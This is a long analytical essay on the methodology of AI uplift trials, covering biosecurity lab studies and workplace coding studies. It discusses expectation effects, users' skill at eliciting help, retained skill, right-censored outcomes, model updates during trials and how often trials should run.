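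The rise from 1.3 to 2 might still be informative if people exaggerate by a constant factor, because the factor would cancel out. But respondents gave both figures in the same survey, so the rise depends partly on their judgement of how good AI was a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would measure the change better.

Uplift researchers sometimes rely on similar judgements. Anthropic's expert graders estimated how much time Claude Mythos 5 had saved. Unlike METR's forecasters, they had seen the finished work, but they still had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

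### Changing beliefs in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues surveyed participants in Active Site's trial in weeks 2 and 8. Between the surveys, the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. The AI arm received newer models during that time, so worse tools are unlikely to explain its change in belief.

Programmers in METR's experiment barely changed their minds, perhaps because they usually finished their tasks and had no visible sign that AI had slowed them down. The beginners often failed, which gave them a reason to doubt the AI. But the AI arm did somewhat better at growing cells, so its members' disappointment does not show that AI was useless. They could not know how they would have done without it. The first survey also came after work had begun, so it missed any change in belief during the first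 days.

The control arm's growing sense of missing out could have discouraged its participants, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of people would normally succeed without AI and 15 per cent with it. If discouragement cuts the control arm's success rate to 8 per cent, the risk ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.9. The trial shows little sign of this. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, and equal numbers kept attending. Discouragement also cannot explain why the control arm did slightly better on the primary endpoint.

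### Bias or part of the effect

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers must choose whether to control for expectations as a bias or accept them as part of realistic AI use. The right choice depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A company that wants to know what would happen after release should include the effect of expectations, because a malicious user would have them too. A company comparing the abilities of two models should try to remove that effect, because publicity about one model could make it look better.

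Even in the first case, volunteers need roughly the same expectations as attackers. Someone who chose to use AI for a dangerous project would probably trust it more than a student randomly assigned to use it. That trust could keep an attacker working after repeated failures, or lead them to follow bad advice. A trial with sceptical volunteers could therefore underestimate or overestimate the uplift.

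Researchers should try to remove the effects of discouragement and of being watched. An attacker in a world without the model would not feel that researchers had denied them anything, and attackers do not normally work under observation. Novelty is a real effect for a first-time user, but it matters less in a project that lasts for months.

Experiments with fake AI give some idea of how much expectations can affect performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues falsely told people solving word puzzles that an AI was supporting them. The participants expected to do better, and those with higher expectations solved more puzzles, though this may only mean that good puzzle-solvers are confident. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), people with a fake AI performed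 better and responded faster even when researchers had told them to expect poor help.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found no such benefit. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, twice under the false impression that AI was assisting them. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6, but measured speed and accuracy hardly changed. Ratings of workload and usability did not improve either, although many students described the AI help as real and nobody suspected a deception. The study was too small to rule out a minor effect. Clicking on targets also leaves little room for persistence, which may matter far more in eight weeks of laboratory work.

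### Projects that people would not otherwise start

Expectations may do the most harm before a project begins, because someone who believes a chatbot can guide them might attempt something they would otherwise have thought hopeless. A trial that assigns the task cannot measure this effect, since everyone in both arms has already agreed to try.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a project without AI and 1 per cent, or ten people, succeed. If AI raises the success rate to 1.3 per cent, a trial would find a risk ratio of 1.3. But if AI also leads twice as many people to try, there are 26 successes, 2.6 times as many as before. Even if the newcomers are only half as likely to succeed as the others, there are 19 or 20. The number of successes could rise even if AI gave no practical help, as long as more people tried because they believed it would.

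In Active Site's trial, more people in the AI arm started the tasks, which Hong and colleagues interpret as AI lowering the barriers to starting. But the participants had already joined a laboratory study with paid sessions, so the result is little evidence of who would begin a project on their own. Researchers could study that decision more directly by randomising access to AI and then letting participants choose between easy work and a difficult but harmless project. This would show whether AI makes people more willing to take on difficult work, though not how many people would attempt a crime.

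### Partial remedies

Blinded assessors and objective endpoints are the easiest remedies to justify, but neither stops participants' beliefs from affecting how hard they work or how long they persist.

A placebo assistant could in principle control for those beliefs, but participants would soon notice if a chatbot couldn't answer biology questions. One that gave plausible wrong answers might worsen the control arm's results and exaggerate uplift. Telling participants to expect little is unlikely to be enough, given the results of the 2023 experiment with a fake AI. It is more practical to give two arms working models of different ability behind the same interface, without revealing which is which. This comparison measures only the better model's advantage over the other one, so researchers would still need an unblinded internet-only arm. At the end, they should ask participants to guess which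 model they had. If most guess correctly, the blinding may have failed, or the better model may have been obvious from its answers.

A run-in period lets everyone use AI on unrelated tasks before randomisation, so some of the novelty wears off. Active Site gave all its participants four hours of AI training, which served partly as a short run-in. A longer run-in might discourage controls more, because they would lose a tool they had grown used to.

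Researchers can measure the effect of novelty by giving some people the tool later than others. In a design that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, one group never receives the new tool, another has it from the start, and a third receives it partway through. From then on, the second and third groups both have the tool, but the second has used it for longer. If the third group gains more during this period, novelty is probably inflating the early results.

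That works well for a website, where one visit has little effect on the next. In a laboratory, the group with AI from the start may have learned more or moved on to harder steps, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of novelty. The design also splits the sample, which leaves too few successes to compare in a trial where successes are already rare. Repeated surveys take far fewer resources. Researchers could ask about expectations before randomisation, just after people learn which arm they are in, and every week or two after that, while also recording effort and completed steps. They should not assume that falling confidence causes poor results, because failing at a task also gives people good reason to lose confidence in the AI.

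## Skill in using AI and skill that remains without it

According to METR, an uplift trial measures the combined effect of the most a model can do and participants' ability to use it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best help out of a model, and people who are bad at it can make a capable model look harmless. A finding of little uplift can go out of date even if nobody releases a better model, because people may learn to use existing models better or get tools that do the prompting for them.

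### Robotics engineers with a coding agent

A model can perform well when used carefully and still not help its intended users. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. All four had used the relevant simulation software for at least seven years. On two days, eight weeks apart, they worked through six kinds of task, such as adapting code from an old project, finding bugs and programming a robot to stack batteries. The engineers did half the tasks with an AI agent and half without it on the first day, then swapped on the second, which one engineer missed.

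The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit when they used the agent, and 14 of 21 when they didn't. The head of the team also graded their solutions from 1 to 5, and a program counted breaches of the company's coding rules.

| Outcome | Day one, with agent | Day one, without | Day two, with agent | Day two, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in time | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
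| Does the solution work? | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Code quality | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Readability | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Breaches of coding rules | 25 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The gap in readability roughly halved, and the gap in rule breaches almost disappeared. Code quality improved less than the table suggests, because the paper's individual grades for the second day without the agent average 2.6, not 2.3. The solutions written with the agent also worked less well than the others, and that gap barely narrowed.

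Fares and Herbold attribute the improvement partly to experience, since the engineers could use the agent in their daily work between the two days. But the researchers also changed the agent. On the first day, the engineers had to call up prepared instructions for common jobs, and did so only once. On the second day, the agent automatically read the programming manual and a set of coding rules. This change could explain the fall in breaches even if nobody had learned anything. The head of the team also knew which solutions came from the agent. Fares and Herbold present the work as a case study and make no causal claims.

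The record of how people used the agent is more informative than the scores. The agent's first answers were often a good start, but the engineers then asked it to make every change, even when it was only adding a comma. It kept rewriting large parts of the code, the conversations grew very long, and the agent drifted away from solutions that had been partly right. The same researchers had earlier got a language model to carry out key steps of three of these tasks by writing the prompts themselves. Those three tasks were among the ones where the engineers did worst with the agent.

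The engineer who used AI almost every day finished one task with the agent on each day, while the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. A sample of four people is too small to establish that, and the agent ran on a free model that fits on a single server, so the results are little evidence about the best models of 2026. The over-reliance on the agent for trivial changes is easier to believe, because it happened on both days.

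### Beginners who did worse than the models alone

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI helped beginners a great deal, but they still wasted much of that help. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with only the internet to just over 17 per cent with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it slightly exaggerates the change.

Beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet in three areas, including practical work with disease-causing organisms (41 to 31 per cent) and solving problems in virology experiments (28 to 22 per cent). The experts scored higher on general laboratory methods, by 33 to 25 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners could take up to an hour and a half, so extra time may explain part of the beginners' advantage.

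The models often did better without the beginners:

| Test | Beginners with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| General laboratory methods | 25% | 49% |
| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 42% | 61% |
| Work with disease-causing organisms | 41% | 41% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best model |

About 83 per cent of participants tried to check the models' answers, and 52 per cent expressed doubt about which model to believe when several gave different answers. Checking is a good habit, but beginners have little knowledge to check answers against. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Safeguards probably explain little of the gap, since the notes of about 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with them.

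In the last row of the table, people seem to have added something, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. That may be right, but the study used only 18 questions from this test, with one participant for each, and the test was one of the two public ones that participants found online. A few copied answers could have produced much of the difference.

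### When the human is the weaker part

Suppose a model working alone answers a share q of questions correctly. Its user keeps a share k of the right answers and corrects a share r of the wrong ones. The two together then score:

accuracy with a user = qk + (1 − q)r

The user improves on the model only if the corrections outnumber the right answers that the user spoils:

(1 − q)r > q(1 − k)

Improving on a model's answers gets harder as models get better. If a model is right half the time, someone who spoils 5 per cent of its right answers needs to correct just over 5 per cent of its wrong ones to do better than the model alone. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the same person has to correct more than 45 per cent of the wrong ones, and the remaining mistakes are presumably the hardest to notice.

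On the test of general laboratory methods, the models alone scored 49 per cent and beginners with AI scored 25. If the beginners saw answers as good as the models gave alone, they kept at most about half of the right ones, and fewer if they corrected any mistakes. Some may have seen worse answers because they used a weaker model or asked an unclear question, but those are failures of elicitation too.

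For a task that ends in a written answer, an attacker can paste in the question and copy the reply. A beginner could therefore score higher than 25 per cent with these models, and a security official should worry about the higher of the two figures. The measured uplift could nearly double without a new model if users trusted the existing ones more. An employer could get the same gain by telling staff to stop second-guessing the AI, but might reasonably refuse, because staff would then also pass on its mistakes.

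As people hand over more of the work to AI, their own skill makes less difference to the result. That would weaken one common reason for reassurance, that most people are bad at using chatbots.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Before their laboratory trial began, Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course to improve their skill with AI. It covered writing prompts, using images and dealing with invented answers, with general examples instead of the trial's own tasks. During the trial, people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem better than a beginner can describe it. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

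People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more skill than the course taught, and recommend stronger and more frequent training. It remains unclear whether heavier use helps, because the interval is wide and people who are stuck ask more questions, which could hide a benefit.

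*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND found by reading the conversations. They examined one planning step in the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them. The choice requires no manual skill, so a good chatbot should be able to help.

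Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 29 had an approach that could have succeeded. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but a method that couldn't work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives that happened to include the right pieces. Because 12 of the 77 people in the arm completed the task, that count made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle.

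The models often gave wrong advice, which partly explains why the trial found no clear benefit. The success rate for the laboratory work would have been 21 per cent if 12 of 56 people had succeeded with a sound plan, but it is 41 per cent with 12 of 29. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%", and there are good reasons not to treat that figure as the rate correct advice would have produced.

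Random assignment determined who got AI, but not who ended up with a workable plan. People who found the right approach despite bad advice were probably more careful or knew more biology, and may also have been better at the laboratory work. Everyone else might have succeeded much less often with the same plan.

Using each person's last attempt also distorts the figure. Someone who tried the right approach early, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong one counts as a planning failure, which makes the laboratory work look easier than it was. Someone who found the right approach with two days left counts as a laboratory failure, which makes the work look harder than it was. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 29 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 25 to 60 per cent.

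These doubts matter a good deal for what the trial would have found with better models. Suppose correct advice had given the other 31 people who requested materials a workable plan:

| Success rate among the other 31 | Successes in the AI arm | Share of the AI arm | Risk ratio against the control arm's 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, as among the 29 | About 25 | 32% | 1.8 |
| Half as high | About 18 | 24% | 1.3 |
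| None | 12 | 16% | 0.8 |

The data are consistent with all three rows. People in the control arm also had to plan this step. Researchers need the same count for both arms to distinguish mistakes that the models caused from mistakes that the models failed to prevent.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential errors. The mid-2025 models were also much worse at handling badly written prompts. Later trials could therefore find more uplift even if their participants are no better at using AI. That seems likely for planning steps like this one, although a model that would answer correctly still can't help someone who never asks the question.

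### What people keep when the AI is gone

Someone can do well with AI without having learned how to do the work. Wiles and colleagues tested this with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. Before the tasks, the AI arm had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, and the control arm had 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer each other's questions) and similar resources.

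The AI arm scored 49 percentage points higher than the control arm in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction, on a scale that compares each person with professional data scientists. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the AI arm did no better than the control arm. Its members were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and more overconfident about its abilities. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

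Participants had little time to learn data science from two tasks in one experiment, so the result does not rule out learning over months of use. Dropout also complicates the result. The experiment involved 986 consultants, the paper's abstract gives a sample of 573, and only 487 submitted work on the tasks. As in the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, the measured gain would be too small if AI kept weaker participants from giving up.

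Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked whether people understand the work they have just done with AI. They randomly assigned 54 computer-science students to use either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page with a simple game. They then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code. Finally, both groups spent up to 20 minutes adding features with only the limited chatbot.

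Students with the agent built a more accurate first version in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about it. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other group, even though they started from better code. The study has no group without AI because the team thought a ban on AI would be hard to enforce. It compares two ways of using AI, so it can't show how much either group would have understood after working without it.

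Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot were better at adding features than those who had used the agent. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that students' poor understanding of the agent's code made it harder to extend. The comparison has the same weakness as the 41 per cent figure in the laboratory trial, because the type of AI affected how accurate the first version was. Students needed more skill to reach a given accuracy with the chatbot than with the agent, so the chatbot users in this comparison may have been better programmers. The team adjusted for scores on a 12-question quiz, but this can only partly solve the problem.

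Students who knew more about web programming built better first versions with the chatbot, but not with the agent. With either tool, they understood their code better than the other students did. If researchers had graded only what students built, they would have wrongly concluded that the agent made beginners as good as experienced students.

### When lasting skill matters for harm

An employer wants staff who can explain their work, fix it during an outage and do the next job better, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the AI is available throughout and the task ends in a document or a computer file, it hardly matters what the attacker remembers afterwards. The consultants' poor results without ChatGPT would therefore not be reassuring if their task had been dangerous.

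Lasting skill matters more when somebody can take the AI away. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close an account when it detects misuse. Let s₀ be a person's chance of success without AI, s₁ the chance with AI throughout, and s₂ the chance if the company cuts off access partway. If the probability of being cut off is d:

uplift = (1 − d)(s₁ − s₀) + d(s₂ − s₀)

Suppose s₀ is 2 per cent, s₁ is 10 per cent and the company catches half of such users. If the users it catches keep none of the benefit they got from the AI, s₂ is also 2 per cent, and average uplift falls from 8 percentage points to 4. If they keep half of the benefit, s₂ is 6 per cent and uplift falls only to 6 points. For a model that people have already downloaded, d is zero, so how much they would retain without it makes no difference.

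People who lose access to an AI still have their saved conversations and notes, as well as what they remember. Someone who has printed a complete plan may lose very little when their account closes, even if they don't understand the plan. The consultants' test measured knowledge, so it can't show how well someone with good notes would do without the AI.

In a laboratory, people have to do the work by hand whether or not AI is available. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire mainly by practice, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. A chatbot can suggest what to practise and explain a failure, but the person keeps the resulting skill after losing access to the chatbot.

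People disagree about how much protection this gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that security specialists rely on it too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their article draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, but it rests on judgement, not an experiment. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the control arm learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, which Hong and colleagues note was hard to reconcile with the belief that beginners need a mentor for such work. But very few people in either arm completed the whole sequence.

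If basic manual skill is easy to acquire, more of the failures come from wrong plans, and better models could quickly prevent many of those failures. Uplift will depend more on whether AI helps people learn from practice if the skill is hard to acquire. The reanalysis of the transcripts favours the first view for one planning step, but it doesn't show how the 27 people with the wrong pieces would have done at the bench.

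Understanding also protects a user against the model's mistakes. A beginner who can't judge a plan has no reason to reject a flawed one. Poor understanding is therefore an obstacle for attackers while models often make mistakes, but it becomes less of an obstacle as models improve.

### Training users, testing models alone and testing again

Researchers can change a trial in several ways to separate the model's contribution from the user's.

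| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training people to use AI | How much help practised users get | A course can teach bad habits |
| Adding a model-only arm | What a user could get by copying | Leaves out physical work and depends on how researchers pose the task |
| Testing everyone again without AI | What people have learned | Doesn't measure the danger while AI is available |

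Training makes volunteers more like attackers who have spent months with a chatbot. Hong and colleagues gave both arms the same course, while Wiles and colleagues trained each arm in its own tools. The second design is useful to an employer, who would normally buy the software and the training together. Neither design shows how much poor elicitation held people back. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign half the AI arm to a short course and the other half to regular coaching throughout the trial.

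More training won't necessarily help. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with consultants, people given GPT-4 and brief training in it chose the right brand less often than people given GPT-4 alone. The robotics engineers had an introduction to their agent on both days and still used it for trivial changes. Complete successes are also rare, so a difference in them would be hard to detect in a trial that coaches half its AI arm. The trial could instead compare how many people in each half arrive at a workable plan, the step where the laboratory participants most clearly needed better help.

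Researchers could also pair beginners with someone who is good at using AI but knows no biology. The skilled partner would write the prompts, and the beginner would do the laboratory work. Few attackers would have such a helper, but the result would suggest what better tools might do for them. METR warns that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

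A model-only arm is much cheaper, since it needs no participants. It works best when the model gets the same tasks as the people and graders can't tell whose answers they are marking. If the model alone does far better than people using it, the users are limiting the results, and uplift could rise quickly as they learn. If both do badly, coaching the users is unlikely to help much.

The model's score depends on how researchers pose the question. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) describes a RAND test in which seven AI agents had to name the right biological software for a stated purpose. Many were right about 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell when the same question came up within a realistic task. Researchers write test questions in advance, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment first has to work out what to ask. Researchers should therefore also test the model on prompts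 written by real beginners, including bad ones.

Companies have begun to extend such tests to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. A simulation can show whether a model can plan the work and respond to results, but not whether a beginner would spoil the sample.

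If a trial tests people again without AI, everyone in both arms must take the second test, whether or not they succeeded at the first. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing only the people who succeeded in each arm, and those two groups may differ in ability. Everyone should also start the second test with the same materials. Balepur and colleagues had good reason to let students extend their own code, because they wanted to know whether the students understood it, but this meant that the quality of the first version could affect the second result.

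For laboratory work, the second test has to include a hands-on task. Near the end of a trial, researchers could take the chatbots away and ask everyone to repeat a short task, letting a random half of each arm keep their notes. The comparison would show how much of the benefit was knowledge or manual skill and how much depended on the notes. This test would take time away from the main tasks, so it is worth adding mainly when a company's case for releasing a model depends on closing the accounts of people who misuse it. A model-only arm, in which the model does the task alone, should be routine for any task that ends in a written plan. It takes little extra work and can stop researchers from concluding that a model is harmless when participants just used it badly.

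## Short trials and models that change

People need time to get good at using AI, and many trials end before they do. Three lengths of time affect what a trial can show, and they rarely match: how long participants work, how long the real project would take, and how long the tested model stays current. Beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks, while an attacker could continue for a year or more. According to METR, AI companies launched four new leading models during those eight weeks.

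### What a short trial misses

The writing tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment took at most half an hour, which is long enough to get a draft from ChatGPT but too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* quotes a senior engineer at Microsoft who often needed many rounds of clarification and correction to get code from an AI agent, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer still found the agent useful because the waits left time to review colleagues' code or attend meetings. A trial that timed a single coding task would have measured the waits but not the other work done during them.

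Mistakes can also take a long time to show. The open-source projects that adopted Cursor lost their gain in speed after two months but kept the more complicated code. In a laboratory, a wrong choice in the first week may cause no trouble until a much later step fails. If the trial ends before then, the participant appears to be making good progress.

Benefits can also appear late. Suppose a project has ten steps that people must do in order, and each step takes five weeks without AI and four weeks with it. If the trial stops before week 40, nobody in either group has finished. If it stops between weeks 40 and 50, everyone with AI has finished and nobody without it has. After week 50, everyone has finished, so the success rates are equal. AI saves a fifth of the time on every step, but the measured difference in success depends on when the trial stops. Counting completed steps would reveal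 the benefit sooner, since by week 20 people with AI would have finished five steps and the others four.

### Four months of coding agents at Microsoft

Few workplace studies last long enough to show whether a gain persists. The Microsoft study covers the 16 weeks from 5 January 2026, around when the company's use of two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, took off. It measures output by the number of pull requests that engineers merged within 28 days of creating them.

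Engineers chose for themselves whether to use the agents. To estimate the effect, the researchers took engineers who used either agent in the first week and compared them with a sample of engineers who never used one. They split the non-users into ten random groups and fitted a model that predicted the adopters' daily output from the output of those groups, using data from the previous 461 days. The model then estimated what the adopters would have produced after 5 January without the agents. This method is known as a synthetic control:

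gain = actual output / predicted output − 1

| Period | Change in merged pull requests | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 115 days | +24% | 15 to 34% |
| February | +29% | 18 to 44% |
| March and April | +20% | 7 to 36% |
| Placebo test with a pretend start in October 2025 | −1% | −11 to 9% |

The researchers conclude that the gain is sustained. It lasted longer than the gain in the Cursor study, and most novelty effects would probably have faded by April. But the estimate fell by about a third between mid-February and the end of March, and the intervals are wide enough to fit either a steady gain or a real decline. If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, it would be below 5 per cent by September. The researchers acknowledge that 16 weeks is too short to detect a slow decline.

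It is also uncertain how much of the gain the agents caused. Engineers who try a new tool in its first week may differ from those who never try it, and the differences can change over time. If many adopters were finishing a large product that spring, the estimated gain would include extra output that the agents didn't cause. The placebo test would not reveal this, because it only checks for false effects before the rollout.

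The team also compared each engineer's output in different weeks. Engineers merged 15 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 per cent more when they used one on five or more days. Fixed differences between engineers cannot explain the gap. But a week with a lot of coding to do produces more pull requests and also gives an engineer more reasons to use an agent, so the researchers treat the result as an association.

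The engineers already had older forms of GitHub Copilot, so the study measures what agents added to those tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools, and they say this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

The data end on 29 April. Soon afterwards, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. A study that needed a year to measure the long-term effect would have lost one of its two tools less than halfway through.

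### Participants who run out of time

Duration matters even more when the main outcome is whether people finish. Someone who has not finished by week eight may be incapable of the task or may only need another week. Statisticians call this outcome right-censored, meaning that the trial ended before researchers could learn when, or whether, the person would succeed. In the laboratory trial, 144 of the 153 participants had not completed the core sequence by the end.

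Hong and colleagues counted all 144 as failures in their main analysis. That correctly describes what people achieved in eight weeks, but not what they could have done with more time. Participants had less than eight weeks for some tasks, such as the RNA task, which opened 23 days before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people gave up on the DNA assembly task and others ran out of time. Only the people who gave up had clearly reached their limit.

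A time-to-success curve uses more of this information by showing what share of people have succeeded by each day. Let nᵢ be the number of people still trying at the start of day i, and dᵢ the number who succeed that day. The usual method, named after the statisticians Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the daily chances of not succeeding:

share succeeding by day t = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

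Someone who leaves on day 20 counts as still trying until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed in the first month, 30 then leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 succeed in the second month. The curve reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Counting everyone who left as a failure would give 16 per cent.

The higher figure assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. Struggling people are more likely to leave, so the true figure is probably between the two. AI can also distort the comparison between the arms if it encourages struggling people to stay. This was probably a small problem in the laboratory trial, where 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm left early or missed too many sessions.

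In the curves for growing cells, half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45. Neither arm reached half on the DNA, virus or RNA tasks, so those tasks have no median time. The same curves give the AI arm an average advantage of six days at growing cells. That calculation stops at day 53 and counts anyone who has not succeeded by then as having taken 53 days, so the six days reflect more people succeeding as well as people succeeding sooner.

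Extending the curves past the end of the trial is much riskier. Suppose 6 per cent of people have succeeded by week eight. The table shows three assumptions that fit this figure equally well.

| Assumption about everyone else | Share succeeding within a year |
|---|---|
| None of them can do the task | 6% |
| They keep succeeding at the same rate | 33% |
| They learn, so their rate of success rises by half every eight weeks | 81% |

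With only four or five successes per arm, the laboratory data cannot show which assumption is closest. The two arms might also follow different patterns, since the control arm could catch up if AI mainly helps people start sooner, but the gap could widen if AI helps them learn from failed attempts. The trial's last few weeks are also a poor guide to what would happen if it ran longer, because someone whose cells die in week seven may not have time to start again.

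Researchers could invite a random sample of the participants in each arm who have not finished to continue for another eight weeks. This would show whether people were still improving, without the researchers having to pay for everyone to stay. Some people might decline, but a bonus could encourage more of them to stay.

### When the model changes during the trial

The longer a trial lasts, the more likely the AI is to change before the end, which is called treatment drift. In the laboratory trial, the AI arm received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The paper lists these as days 28 and 35, but the dates show that these are session numbers, not calendar days. Participants therefore had GPT-5 for about the last 12 of their 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for about the last five. The overall result mostly concerns models released before the trial began.

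The mix of models also varied by task. Half of the participants in the AI arm had succeeded at growing cells before GPT-5 arrived. The RNA task opened later, so participants had GPT-5 for about 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could work on it. If AI helped more with one task than the other, the newer models could be part of the reason.

Comparing the AI arm before and after 7 August would not isolate GPT-5's effect. By then, participants had six weeks of practice, and many of the most capable had already finished the easier tasks. The control arm could help correct for practice, but AI had already affected who was still working on each task.

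Active Site knew when the new models arrived, but providers can change a model without telling anyone, as one did during the cybersecurity study. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests for such changes, which give AI models 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, and record which ones they answer. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent.

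If a trial had used that model with its ordinary safeguards, participants would have had a noticeably more helpful assistant after the change. Paskov and colleagues point out that providers can also change a model's hidden instructions or the tools it can use. An unannounced change of this kind could therefore affect even a trial without safety filters, such as Active Site's.

A model update is harder to deal with if the provider gives it to some accounts before others, because people in the AI arm then use different models at the same time. Researchers could detect this by sending the same harmless questions from several accounts every day. They would need to repeat each question, because a model's answers can vary even when nobody has changed it.

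### One fixed model or the newest available

A trial with a fixed model and a trial that adds each new release can both be valid, but they estimate different effects.

| Decision | Most useful estimate |
|---|---|
| Whether a company should release a particular model | The effect of that model, with and without its safeguards |
| Whether to let anyone download a model's files | The effect of that model as users and tools improve over several years |
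| Whether a government needs new defences | The effect of whatever is newest over the length of a real project |
| Whether an employer should buy an AI subscription | The effect of the service, including future upgrades |

The difference is greatest for long projects. Someone who gets stuck in March can try again in June with a better model, so the outcome of a year-long project may depend more on the best model available near the end than on the one at the start. A trial that keeps adding models includes this effect, unlike a trial with a fixed model, but a company that sees a large effect cannot tell which model caused it.

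Users' skill changes too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform after using a newly released model for a few years. A company that publishes a model's files needs to know the latter, because it cannot withdraw the model when users improve. An eight-week trial cannot measure this, although coaching some participants would give a rough idea.

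### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author on the laboratory trial, argues that companies cannot run a trial like it for every release. They typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, possibly more often later, with quick automated tests for each model in between. The trials would check whether good scores on the quick tests mean that people can do more in a laboratory with the model's help.

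The proposal applies only to releases that companies can largely reverse, and only if a few months of extra danger would be tolerable.

Those few months could easily become a year. Let T be the time between the starts of successive trials and L the time from the start of a trial to its published result. If each trial tests the newest model available at its start, a new model is in use, on average, for this long before a result covers it:

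average wait = L + T/2

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months later. If trials started every six months with the same delay, results on a new model would arrive an average of 11 months after its release, and at most 14. Running a trial every three months would reduce the average only to 9.5 months, while keeping the six-month schedule and halving the time to results would reduce it to seven. Faster reporting therefore seems a better first investment than more frequent trials. Companies and governments might also see results before publication, which would shorten their wait.

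The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with two automated biology tests, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, so starting one every six months would require two or three such teams at once, unless later trials are much quicker to prepare. Righetti expects preparation to get faster and suggests that AI companies could share the cost or that government institutes could run the trials.

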